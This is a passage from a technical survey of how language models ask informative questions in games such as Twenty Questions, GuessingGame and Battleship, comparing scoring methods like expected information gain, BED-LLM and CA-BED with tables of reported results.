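The second score takes its list of objects from ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday knowledge that links, for example, "knife" to "sharp" and "cutting". A program converts the answer into a vector, a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ConceptNet terms whose vectors are similar enough to it. It then keeps the remaining objects linked to at least one of those terms. The gain is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the number of objects before the answer to the number after it. For example, an answer that reduces 1,000 objects to 250 gains 2 bits.

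This method takes little compute and needs no interpreter, but ConceptNet has gaps. If it has no link between the hidden object and the property in the answer, the program removes the hidden object and still records a gain. The method also compares only the text of the answer with the graph, and a bare "no" contains almost nothing to compare. In the standard game, 94% of Llama's questions were yes-or-no.

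### Rules that changed which questions the models asked

| Asker | Rule | Games won | Questions per won game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes-or-no questions only | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 39.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | never the same type twice in a row | 80.0% | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open questions and direct guesses only | 97.4% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | none | 64.1% | 20.1 |
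| GPT-4o | open questions and direct guesses only | 98.5% | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | none | 74.1% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | open questions and direct guesses only | 87.3% | 13.4 |

Llama could ask open questions from the start but did so only 5.9% of the time. The rise from 32.1% to 39.4% is therefore weak evidence about open questions, and the jump to 97.4% is the better test.

The rule against repeating a question type was meant to stop runs of near-identical questions, such as whether the object comes from Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Such questions fell from 14.4% of the total to 1.3%. But the rule also raised the share of open questions from 5.9% to 41.8%, so the rise to 80.0% may be due as much to the open format as to the variety of questions. Applying the rule to a game with only yes-or-no questions would separate the two effects.

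With open questions, how much the asker learns also depends more on how much the answerer says. If the object is an abacus, a full answer to "What do people use it for?" almost identifies it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a model being trained to ask questions gets credit without learning to ask well if the simulated user reveals its goal in reply to a generic question. They instruct their simulated user to give details only when the question is specific and relevant. The answerer in GuessingGame had no such instruction, so part of the 97.4% may be due to how much it revealed.

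Attribute questions were the most common type (38%) and had the highest average gain on both scores. When Llama could ask only one type of question, plus direct guesses, it won 35.8% of games with attribute questions, 31.0% with function questions and 18.4% with location questions. The belief-shift score ranks the three types in the same order as these win rates, but the ConceptNet score ranks location above function.

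Hutson and colleagues treat the matching order as evidence for the belief-shift score. However, the win rates also depend on how many different questions there are of each type. An object has a size, a shape, a colour and a material, but perhaps only one or two usual places. In the location-only games, 48% of the questions were near-repeats, so a first question about location could be excellent even though a long series of them is not.

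The value of a question type also changes during a game. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a test in which models ask about an object's physical properties, reports useful gains from material and shape questions in the first five turns. After that the gains fell towards zero, although the models kept asking about different kinds of property.

### What the link with shorter games can show

Hutson and colleagues found that games with a belief-shift score one standard deviation higher were 43% shorter, compared with 19% for the ConceptNet score. They also scored games played by two of the researchers and two volunteers, who played 40 games each. The correlation between average belief shift and game length was −0.95 for the researchers, −0.90 for the volunteers and −0.63 for Llama. They suggest that the belief-shift score may measure how informative questions are in general, but they call the evidence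 preliminary.

Some of this agreement comes from how they set up the scores. They tried several settings on 40 games and chose ones that predicted short games well. On those games, the correlation was −0.78 with the chosen cutoff for dropping properties, 35%. It was −0.10 at 45% and +0.45 at 65%, where higher scores went with longer games. The ConceptNet score was similarly sensitive, and only the chosen one of seven similarity thresholds gave a statistically significant effect on game length. The −0.63 also seems to rest on far fewer than 858 games, since its printed p-value (1.5 × 10⁻¹³) matches a sample of about 110 games.

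The printed formula would create part of the correlation even if the questions made no difference. The belief starts empty, so every property named after the first answer is new, and that answer scores between 37 and 40 bits whatever the question was. This adds at least 7 bits to the average gain per question in a 5-question game, but less than 1 bit in a 50-question game. A short game would therefore get a high average even if its later questions were poor. Leaving out the first turn would show how much of the correlation remains, for both people and models.

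Easy objects are another possible cause, because a distinctive object may produce clear answers and a quick win even if the asker has no skill. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains models to gather evidence over several turns, raises the same doubt about its own results. Cumulative gain averaged 4.06 when the final answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong, but the successful cases may have been easier.

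A large shift in belief can also lead away from the truth. Warstadt and Agha, in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*, describe a race in which the favourite has an 80% chance of winning until a rival pulls ahead, which cuts the chance to 20%. The entropy is 0.72 bits before and after, so the realised information gain is zero, but the belief has shifted by 1.2 bits. If the favourite recovers and wins, the shift was in the wrong direction but still counts as 1.2 bits.

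When Keh and colleagues made their program apply every belief update twice, games with ten similar photographs shortened from 2.74 turns to 1.60, but accuracy dropped from 81% to 72% because the program became confident too quickly. In GuessingGame, a wrong guess does not end the game, which gives some protection against overconfidence, but the score for each answer still does not measure whether the belief moved towards the hidden object.

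The interpreter adds its own uncertainty. Hutson and colleagues used one interpreter and recommend testing others. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, asked 11 open models whether given pieces of information were worth pursuing for given purposes. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their judgments was only 0.20 to 0.60. Interpreters might agree more often when naming an object's properties, since that task is more factual, but this needs checking before comparing scores from different interpreters.

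### Scoring progress towards the truth

Even when the asker has no list of candidates, the researcher knows the hidden target and can use it to score questions. Deng and colleagues measure how much an answer raises the probability that a model assigns to the user's true goal. With this measure, an answer in GuessingGame that raised the probability of "abacus" from 1% to 4% would score 2 bits, and one that lowered it would score below zero. The score would still depend on which model supplies the probabilities.

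Yes-or-no questions can be scored without such a model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) estimates the information per question from the share of "yes" replies, so 50% gives 1 bit and 20% gives 0.72 bits. Models with higher estimates generally won more often, but Grok 4.6 won 75% of its games at 0.925 bits per question, a larger share than GLM-5.3 won at 0.990. Averaging the replies can also hide bad questions. If half of an asker's questions are certain to get a "yes" and the other half are certain to get a "no", the estimate is 1 bit per question even though the answers provide no information.

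Gao and colleagues directly score how close the asker's guesses are to the truth. In their game, the asker sees the problem that a recent machine-learning paper addresses and has 100 yes-or-no questions to work out the paper's solution. It writes its best guess after every ten questions, and three judge models rate each guess from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the six models and kept improving throughout. GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B gained almost nothing after question 30.

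They also tested whether the early questions caused the later success. For each paper, they took a model's best and worst games, cut both off after 30 questions and had the same model continue each one three times. Across the four models tested, the better opening was still ahead at question 100 for 73% to 79% of papers. The model's ability and the paper's difficulty can't explain that lead, because both openings were compared using the same model and paper.

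In another test, GPT-5.4 and the three weaker models that had stalled each proposed a question every round, and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the average score was between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose, more than a point above what the weaker models scored with only their own questions. The weaker models could pick out useful questions they had not come up with.

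## Twenty Questions with an explicit calculation of the best question

If a model can recognise a good question but often fails to ask one, a program could choose the question instead. BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, uses the language model as a source of knowledge and a formula to compare possible questions. With GPT-4o guessing animals, it raised the success rate from 45% to 93%. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, which gives some evidence about what goes wrong in *direct prompting*, asking a model for its next question with no outside calculation.

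### How BED-LLM chooses a question

The asker knows only that the target is an animal, a celebrity or a thing. Before each question, the program goes through these steps:

1. It asks the model for a varied list of about 15 candidates that fit the answers so far.
2. It checks each candidate against every earlier answer. If the model gives an answer less than a 20% probability for that candidate, the program drops the candidate. It keeps candidates from the previous turn that fit the newest answer, asks for more if the list is short, and gives all the survivors equal probability.
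3. It shows the survivors to the model and asks for 15 questions that would divide them roughly evenly.
4. It obtains the model's probability of each possible answer for every pair of candidate and question, then calculates each question's EIG.
5. It asks the question with the highest EIG and records the reply. If only one candidate survives, it asks about that one directly.

With 15 candidates and 15 questions, step 4 requires 225 sets of probabilities on every turn.

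The celebrity example from the first section, in which the asker is looking for a man born in the twentieth century, shows what step 4 does. The probabilities of "yes" in the table are invented. With five candidates, they produce the same scores as the example, which were also invented.

| Candidate | "Is this person European?" | "Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal?" |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama | 0.02 | 0.25 |
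| Steve Irwin | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Hugh Laurie | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Banksy | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Elvis Presley | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Average probability of "yes" | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Entropy of the answer (bits) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Average entropy once the man is known (bits) | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| EIG (bits) | 0.80 | 0.01 |

For each man, the model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer about where he comes from, so most of the uncertainty about that answer comes from not knowing who he is. Its probabilities for the answer about metal are similar for all five men, so that answer would hardly change the belief about who he is.

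Two of the example's three other questions score about zero. The answer to "Was this person born in Antarctica?" is "no" for every candidate, and an earlier answer already settles "Was this person born in the 19th century?" The third question, "Is this person an artist?", scores 0.15 bits. Its answer has only 0.56 bits of entropy, and 0.41 bits remain even when the asker knows who the man is, perhaps because it is unclear whether singers and actors count as artists.

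*Even splitting* is a simpler rule that picks the question that divides the candidates most evenly, assuming each candidate has one definite answer to each question. This assumption can make the rule overrate a question such as the one about metal. If a program drew one definite answer per man from the probabilities in the table, it would get a 2-to-3 split 46% of the time, and the metal question would then look as good as the one about Europe.

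### Results with six models

Choudhury and colleagues used 100 targets in each of the three categories. OpenAI's o3 generated the list of animals, while the celebrities and things came from the earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A second copy of the asker's model answered each question, given the target and the current question but not the rest of the conversation. The success rate is the share of games in which the asker's best guess at the end of the game was right.

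The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B. All are much less capable than the models in use in December 2026. The last column of the table gives the success rate averaged over the 18 combinations of model and category.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | GPT-4o, celebrities | GPT-4o, things | All models and categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 45% | 45% | 34% | 30% |
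| Written reasoning before each question | 62% | 63% | 49% | 40% |
| Even splitting | 83% | 63% | 40% | 55% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% | 71% |
| BED-LLM without the filter on candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% | 27% |
| BED-LLM with the model picking the question | 70% | 50% | 42% | 39% |
| BED-LLM ignoring noise in the answers | 88% | 64% | 49% | 58% |

BED-LLM did best in all 18 combinations. Its smallest gain over direct prompting was 16 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on things, and its largest was 72 points, for Mistral Large on celebrities. Each success rate for a single model and category has a standard error of up to 5 points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better unless they recur across models.

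BED-LLM has an advantage when the same model asks and answers, because the probabilities in step 4 come from the model that will answer. Choudhury and colleagues also paired different models for this reason, and BED-LLM kept its lead. When they gave Qwen2.5-72B up to 50 turns, the gap between methods narrowed in the later turns. Part of BED-LLM's lead at 20 turns is therefore speed, since the simpler methods solve some of the same games later. BED-LLM also improved film recommendations, though by less.

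### Removing one part at a time

Without the filter, BED-LLM did slightly worse on average than direct prompting. This may be because a correct EIG formula can still select a redundant question when the candidates contradict earlier answers. In one example, the asker had learned that the target was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini then listed 15 people, including Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. With two women among the 15 candidates, "Is this person a woman?" has a calculated EIG of 0.57 bits, although the asker already knows the answer.

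The filter also doesn't help much without the calculation. In one variant, the model picked the question it judged most informative from the same kind of proposed questions, based on filtered candidates. GPT-4o reached 70% on animals this way, compared with 93% when the program calculated the EIG. GPT-4o-mini reached 47%, barely more than its 44% with direct prompting. These models could often write a good question and then fail to choose it. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that weaker models could pick useful questions proposed by others, but they tested newer models on a different task.

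The variant that ignores noise chooses the question whose answer has the highest entropy, without subtracting the entropy that remains once the target is known. It averaged 58%, close to the 55% for even splitting. Most of BED-LLM's advantage over even splitting therefore comes from the subtraction, which needs no extra calls to the model because the program already has the probabilities. The subtraction added 20 points on average for celebrities and about 10 for animals and things, perhaps because questions about people more often have answers that stay unclear even when the asker knows who the person is.

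Choudhury and colleagues also tested the formula that directly measures uncertainty about the target. For this version, the program asked the model how probable each candidate would be after each possible answer, rather than how each candidate would answer. The two formulas agree when all the probabilities come from one consistent belief, but a language model's separate predictions may not be consistent with each other. This version averaged 42%. Its poor performance fits another result. When the researchers asked a model 200 times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh, made up most of the replies. BED-LLM asks for a varied list of candidates and weights them equally, so it doesn't rely on these probabilities.

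In a further test, the program included the earlier questions and answers when it asked the model what the answer to a new question would be for a known candidate. Success fell in 13 of 15 combinations of model and category, and by an average of 4.5 points over all 15, even though the earlier exchange should be irrelevant once the candidate is known.

Together, these tests suggest that the models have trouble keeping candidates consistent with earlier answers and comparing questions accurately. They are less direct evidence about direct prompting, because each test removes a part from BED-LLM instead of adding one to direct prompting. The success rate also depends on the final guess, which a filter can improve without better questions. Applying the same filter to guesses made after direct prompting would show how much of the rise from 45% to 93% comes from the questions.

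### Missing candidates, cost and weaker results elsewhere

BED-LLM can only compare candidates that the model generates. If the hidden object is missing from the list, the chosen question may separate the listed candidates well and still reveal little about it. The program requests new candidates as the game continues, so the hidden object can still be added, but this may happen too late. This may be one reason for the lower success rates in the "things" category, which mixes plants, clothing, professions, events and mythical creatures.

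A short list of candidates seems to be enough for ranking questions when the model can produce suitable ones. In one turn of a game with GPT-4o-mini, five questions ranked in the same order with 10 candidates as with 85. However, this is only one turn, and all 85 candidates came from the same model, so a longer list would still leave out any possibilities that the model consistently misses.

The equal weights also discard information. Suppose the observed answer has a probability of 0.25 under one candidate and 0.99 under another. If the two candidates started out equally likely, Bayes' rule would make the second about four times as likely as the first. BED-LLM keeps both with the same weight because 0.25 is above the cutoff. The EIG calculation is therefore based on a more precise update than the one the program makes.

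On 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, direct prompting took 26 minutes and BED-LLM took 2 hours 29 minutes, or 5.6 times as long. The even-splitting rule took about as long as BED-LLM, so BED-LLM's higher accuracy required almost no extra time. The version that measures belief over candidates directly took more than 41 hours.

The method was less successful when Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) ran it with Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*. It did only modestly better than the same model with written reasoning, and in some categories it did worse than the model without reasoning. One game took 2,376 seconds, about 40 minutes, compared with 39 seconds for a version they had trained to ask better questions. Choudhury and colleagues' games averaged about a minute and a half, so the running time depends heavily on the hardware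 and on how the program runs the calls.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found equally uneven results in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. With Qwen2.5-14B, BED-LLM beat direct prompting on plants but scored well below it on animals.

Small size alone does not explain these results, since Llama 3.1 8B rose from 8% to 63% on animals in the original experiment. Kriz and colleagues suggest that the model's own probabilities may be too poor to support the calculation. The scoring may also matter, because Hartmann and colleagues required the asker to name the target within the 20 turns, while Choudhury and colleagues collected a guess outside the game. Both later teams used BED-LLM as a comparison for their own training methods, so they may have spent less effort adapting it to their models. The gains in the original table therefore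 do not reliably predict how much a different model would improve.

### Even splitting with simulated future questions

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used the idea of splitting the candidates evenly before BED-LLM did, and combined it with a simulation of the questions that might follow. The model proposes several questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining candidates by whether the answer would be "yes" or "no". It then proposes further questions for each group, building a tree of possible conversations up to three questions deep.

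If answers are certain, a question's EIG equals the entropy of its answer. Hu and colleagues reduced this score further for uneven splits:

$$\text{reward} = \frac{H(\text{answer})}{1 + |p_{\text{yes}} - p_{\text{no}}| / \lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the shares of candidates in the two groups, and a smaller $\lambda$ makes the penalty stronger. An 8-to-8 split of 16 animals scores 1. A 4-to-12 split has an EIG of 0.81 bits but scores 0.54 when $\lambda$ is 1. The program adds the rewards along each branch, averages over the simulated answers and follow-up questions, and asks the question with the highest total.

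The main test was a game with 111 common animals, places, foods and objects. When GPT-4 had the full list, the method raised its success rate from 50.5% to 71.2%. When GPT-4 had to generate the candidates itself, the method raised it from 48.6% to 55.3%. The other four models also improved when they had the list, with gains ranging from 4.5 points for Llama 3 70B to 14.4 points for Claude 3 Opus. In a separate task, diagnosing faults in devices, GPT-4 improved from 43.7% to 67.3%.

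Written reasoning alone lowered GPT-4's success with the 111-item list to 20.7%, but it raised GPT-4o's success on animals from 45% to 62% in the BED-LLM experiment. Its effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompt.

Hu and colleagues recognised that their rule is unrealistic because it treats answers as certain. Not having a fever, for instance, makes COVID-19 less likely but does not rule it out. Under the rule, one misjudged answer can permanently remove the right candidate.

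### Softer beliefs and two-question planning

Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *CA-BED*, kept the tree of future questions but replaced the firm yes-or-no groups with probabilities. Their program, CA-BED, lets the model propose three questions at a time and looks two questions ahead. It works backwards through the tree:

- At the end of each branch, it calculates the total fall in entropy since the start of the game.
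- After each simulated answer, it assumes that the asker will choose the best follow-up question.
- For each question, it averages over the answers according to their probabilities.

This rule can avoid the mistake in the first section's example, where the greedy asker, because of its first question, gained less information from two questions than the best plan would have.

The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. With three questions and two answers at each step, the tree has 36 endpoints after two steps and would have 216 after three. The program avoids some of this computation by storing and reusing the answer probabilities.

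CA-BED also softens the model's answer probabilities with the rule

$$P' = 0.7\,P + 0.3$$

A candidate keeps its full weight if the model assigns the observed answer a probability of 100% for that candidate, and 30% of its weight if the model assigns a probability of 0%. The game stops when one candidate reaches a probability of 80%.

Arnould and colleagues tested the method on the same 111 items, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the answerer. They also ran Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened answers and the same 80% threshold, and a version of CA-BED that asks multiple-choice questions.

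| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7% | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, softened answers | 90.1% | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| CA-BED | 82.9% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| CA-BED, multiple choice | 89.2% | not reported | not reported |

GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are from 2026, so an outside calculation can still help some models much newer than GPT-4o. Both are small models, however, and the results do not show whether the calculation would help the strongest current ones.

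For DeepSeek-V3.2, softening the answers accounts for the whole gain. It raised Uncertainty of Thoughts from 60.4% to 90.1%, above CA-BED, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. With the newer askers, CA-BED scored higher, again with overlapping ranges. Every planning method in the comparison looked two questions ahead, so the experiment can't show how much this contributed compared with looking only one question ahead.

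The length of the games helps explain the effect of softening. The original Uncertainty of Thoughts took 7.2 turns on average, close to the 6.8 bits of entropy in a list of 111 items. It was nearly as fast as possible but lost about 40% of games. If one error about the hidden item is enough to lose, an error on 7% of questions would produce that loss rate.

Softening the answers lets the asker recover from such errors but requires more questions. With two equally likely candidates left, an answer that fits only one of them raises that candidate's probability to 1/1.3, or 77%, which is just short of the threshold, so the asker needs more evidence. Both methods with softened answers averaged 12.8 turns. When Arnould and colleagues kept the softening but required complete certainty before stopping, Uncertainty of Thoughts used nearly all its 20 turns.

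The multiple-choice version shortened the average game from 12.8 to 8.8 turns. In the detective task from AR-Bench, however, CA-BED found the murderer in 38.0% of cases with multiple choice and 46.0% with yes-or-no questions, compared with 27.6% for direct prompting. The model had difficulty writing answer options that did not overlap.

CA-BED needs a complete list of candidates before the game starts. Arnould and colleagues describe direct prompting as receiving only the conversation so far, so the list may have given CA-BED an additional advantage. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with the same 111 items, showing the list to directly prompted models raised the success rate by 2 percentage points for GPT-4 and 17 for Llama 3 70B.

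Another result casts some doubt on the idea that direct prompting produces poor questions. Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to DeepSeek's reasoning model and asked it for the answer. It was right in 94.6% of the games played with direct prompting, although the original asker had won only 57.7%. For CA-BED, the figures were 85.6% and 82.9%. Arnould and colleagues suggest that games with direct prompting include more guesses at specific objects, and that the answer is easy to find once the answerer confirms a guess. But a confirmed guess would have told the original asker the answer too. Perhaps the asker often had enough information and failed to use it, as Qwen3-8B did in Guess My City. Reading the lost games would show whether this happened.

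### How much planning ahead could add

BED-LLM looks only one question ahead. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which uses the game to study how models update beliefs, similarly looks one step ahead when choosing among up to 15 proposed questions. Kriz and colleagues tested longer planning by training askers on the information gained over one, two or three questions. The longer horizons helped slightly in Twenty Questions. They helped much more in a disease-identification task designed so that an initially uninformative question makes later ones useful. These results fit the first section's argument that looking ahead adds little when an asker can word its own questions freely.

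Measuring the loss exactly requires a game with a fixed set of questions. Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, built one from tables that list the attributes of each object. The asker chooses one attribute per turn, and a program looks up its value for the hidden object. A second program works out the smallest possible average number of questions. For any set of candidates $C$ that the questions can still divide, this number is

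$$V(C) = \min_q \left(1 + \sum_a \frac{|C_a|}{|C|}\, V(C_a)\right)$$

where $C_a$ is the set of candidates left if question $q$ receives answer $a$. The value is zero when one candidate remains or no question can separate the rest.

With two candidates, one question is enough. With four, an even split uses one question and leaves two candidates, for a total of 2. Asking about a single candidate instead uses one question and leaves three candidates with probability 3/4. Three candidates need 5/3 questions on average, so the total is 1 + 3/4 × 5/3 = 2.25. The program repeats this comparison for every set of candidates that the game can reach, which becomes impractical for large tables.

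Dutta and colleagues tested seven models: Grok 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The tables covered 25 or 100 places, cars or animals with yes-or-no attributes, and 100 to 300 abstract objects with attributes such as colour and shape. The models steadily reduced the uncertainty but asked more than the optimal number of questions.

Part of this gap comes from missing information rather than poor planning. The prompts printed in the paper name the attributes but do not give their values for each object, while the optimal program has the whole table. A model can use general knowledge to judge which attribute divides places or animals well, but it cannot know in advance whether colour or shape splits a set of abstract objects more evenly. Showing the models the table would separate the two causes.

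## Battleship: people and models choosing between asking and acting

Battleship players have to decide when to stop asking questions and shoot, as well as what to ask next, which is the only decision for the asker in a guessing game. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in games played by 42 people and three language models: Llama-4-Scout, GPT-4o and GPT-5. All three models are older than those in use in December 2026.

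### Turning a question into a program

In early Battleship experiments, psychologists had people search a board alone by turning over its tiles. Rothe and colleagues let people ask questions instead. They showed 40 people 18 partly revealed 6-by-6 boards, each with three hidden ships, and collected one question from each person for each board. Of the 605 questions they could score, only 3% asked for something the board already showed.

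The best questions were rare, however. On all 18 boards, the most common level of EIG was well below the highest. People asked how many tiles a ship had 185 times but asked for the position of one of its tiles only 47 times, although the question about position was often far more informative. In later experiments, people strongly preferred the best questions when judging questions written by others. Like the weaker models in Gao and colleagues' game, they could recognise better questions than they came up with.

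The researchers calculated the EIG of a question in ordinary language by turning the question into a program. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) treats a question as a program that outputs an answer when it runs on a board. "How many tiles is the blue ship?" becomes a program that counts blue tiles. Suppose 100 equally likely boards fit the revealed tiles, and the program outputs 2 on 50 of them, 3 on 25 and 4 on 25. The entropy of the answer is 1.5 bits, which is also the question's EIG if the answerer makes no mistakes.

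Rothe and colleagues wrote the programs for their 605 questions by hand. In *Loose LIPS Sink Ships*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2024) used language models to write both the questions and the programs. On the same 18 boards, people's questions had an average EIG of 1.27 bits. GPT-4's averaged 0.77 bits, even though its prompt included examples of human questions. Of the GPT-4 questions that it could translate into a valid program, a third were redundant. Giving GPT-4 a picture of the board worked no better than leaving the board out. But when a program chose the best of ten proposed questions, GPT-4 and the small open model CodeLlama-7b both beat the human average.

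### Fifteen questions and forty shots

The 2018 and 2024 experiments scored single questions on boards frozen partway through a game. Grand and colleagues extended the task to whole games with two players. The asker, called the Captain, starts with a blank 8-by-8 board that hides four ships, each two to five tiles long. On each turn, the Captain either asks a question or shoots at a tile to reveal what is there. The answerer, called the Spotter, sees the whole board but can reply only "yes" or "no". The Captain can ask up to 15 questions and take up to 40 shots.

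There are about a billion possible boards, or roughly 30 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can supply at most 15 bits, so the asker can't locate every ship through questions alone.

The 42 people played in 21 pairs, and each pair played six games, for a total of 126. Partners swapped roles between games and earned a bonus of 20 cents for each hit, minus 10 cents for each miss. Each model played 54 games as the asker, three on each of the 18 boards the people had used. GPT-5 was the answerer in all 54.

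The main measure is a targeting score, which rewards finding the ships with few wasted shots:

$$\text{targeting score} = \frac{2 \times \text{hits}}{\text{shots} + \text{ship tiles}}$$

If the ships cover 14 tiles, an asker that hits them all in 28 shots scores 0.67, and one that needs only 20 shots scores 0.82. The formula does not include questions, so using all 15 allowed questions does not lower the score. In a real conversation, each question takes up the user's time.

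### Expected gain when one answer in ten is wrong

The program can't run every question on a billion boards, so it keeps a weighted sample of boards that fit the revealed tiles. It assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, a rate that Grand and colleagues based on GPT-5's accuracy as an answerer. After each answer, the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying them by 0.9 for boards that agree with the answer and by 0.1 for the rest.

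If $p$ is the total weight of the boards on which the true answer is "yes", the EIG of a question is

$$\text{EIG} = H_b(0.1 + 0.8\,p) - H_b(0.1)$$

where $H_b(x)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that has probability $x$ of being "yes". This is the first section's second formula for EIG, applied to yes-or-no replies. A question that splits the weight evenly reaches the maximum of 0.531 bits. A question that is true of a quarter of the weight has an EIG of 0.41 bits, and one that is true of a tenth has 0.21.

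Under this formula, even an exact repeat of a question can have a positive EIG. After a "yes" to a question that splits the boards evenly, the boards that agree with the answer hold 90% of the weight, so asking the same question again has an EIG of 0.21 bits. The second reply would help catch an error in the first if errors were independent, but an answerer that misunderstood the question would probably misunderstand it again. A question counts as redundant only when its EIG is zero, so the reported shares of redundant questions may leave out some exact repeats.

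### How people and models played

The table shows how the askers performed without help from a program. The fourth column estimates the total information gained from questions per game, calculated as the number of questions times the average EIG. The last row shows a program that asks no questions and always shoots at the tile most likely to hold a ship, given the tiles revealed so far.

| Asker | Questions per game | EIG per question (bits) | EIG per game (bits) | Redundant questions | Shots per game | Targeting score |
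|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.9 | 2.8% | 28.3 | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 3.6 | 18.5% | 30.4 | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 4.2 | 14.6% | 36.6 | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 3.8 | 0.2% | 22.8 | 0.716 |
| Program with no questions | 0 | – | 0 | – | 28.8 | 0.614 |

People averaged 0.351 bits, the value the formula gives for a question whose answer is "yes" on about 19% of the boards. GPT-4o's average was lower mainly because it asked more redundant questions. If redundant questions were excluded, GPT-4o would average about 0.35 bits and people about 0.36. Llama-4-Scout would still be lower, at about 0.30.

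The two weaker models seem to have had trouble using what they had learned, as in Guess My City. Poor questions can't explain their low scores, because over a whole game their questions should have provided more information than people's did, and about as much as GPT-5's. Yet Llama-4-Scout hit only 63% of the ship tiles, slightly fewer than an asker that fired all 40 shots at random.

People did not make full use of the answers they got either. They asked about eight questions per game, but the program matched their targeting score without asking any. People ask useful questions but apparently can't combine the replies and the revealed tiles as precisely as a program can.

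Among the 21 human pairs, those that asked more questions usually scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.68). The questions may have helped, but more careful pairs might also have both asked more and aimed better. This pattern did not hold among the models, where GPT-5 asked the fewest questions and scored highest. People and GPT-5 asked several questions early and saved some for later, while Llama-4-Scout tended to use all 15 at the start, before any shots had shown where more information would help.

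### Calculating the question, the shot and the choice between them

Grand and colleagues then let a program take over one decision at a time. Its three calculations all use the same weighted sample of boards.

To choose a question, the program gets up to ten proposals from the model, turns each into Python code, runs the code on the sampled boards and picks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG). To choose a shot, it takes each hidden tile and adds up the weights of the boards that have a ship there. The tile with the largest total is the most likely hit.

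The third calculation decides whether to ask or shoot. The program takes the question with the highest EIG and works out how good the next shot would be after each possible reply. It asks the question if

$$0.95 \times \text{expected hit probability after the answer} > \text{hit probability now}$$

and otherwise shoots. Both probabilities refer to the best available shot. The factor of 0.95 slightly favours a shot now over a better one later.

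Suppose the sample has ten boards of equal weight, and tile C3 holds a ship on four of them. No other tile holds a ship on more boards, so the best shot has a 40% chance of a hit. The answer to the chosen question is "yes" on five boards, including all four with a ship on C3.

- After a "yes", those five boards have a weight of 0.18 each and the other five have 0.02 each. The chance of a hit on C3 rises to 4 × 0.18 = 72%.
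- After a "no", the weights are the other way round. The best tile is now F6, which holds a ship on three of the five favoured boards and on none of the others, so its chance is 3 × 0.18 = 54%.

The two replies are equally likely, so the expected chance after asking is 63%. Multiplying this by 0.95 gives about 60%. The program asks because this is more than 40%.

Suppose the asker has already hit part of a ship, and tile D5 holds a ship on eight of the ten boards. The question again splits the boards 5 to 5. D5 holds a ship on all five boards where the answer is "yes" and on three of the other five. It remains the best shot after either reply, with a 96% chance of a hit after a "yes" and 64% after a "no". These average to 80%, the same as before the question. The program shoots because 0.95 × 80% is 76%, which is less than the 80% chance of a hit without asking. The question has the maximum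 EIG of 0.531 bits, but its value of information for the next shot is zero.

The program has to pick the best tile separately for each reply, as in these examples. The equation in the paper instead averages over the replies for one fixed tile. That average always equals the tile's current probability, so a program that followed the equation literally would never ask a question. The paper's written explanation describes picking the best tile for each reply, and the program did ask questions in the experiment.

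The rule also compares shooting only with asking the question that has the highest EIG, which may not be the question that would most improve the next shot. In an example from Rothe and colleagues, asking how many tiles the ships cover rules out many boards, but the answer often does little to show which tiles they are.

### What each calculation added

The table gives the targeting score for each combination that Grand and colleagues tested. They did not run the ask-or-shoot rule with GPT-5 because of the cost.

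| Decisions made by the program | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.367 | 0.450 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.685 | 0.727 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.741 | 0.753 | 0.722 |
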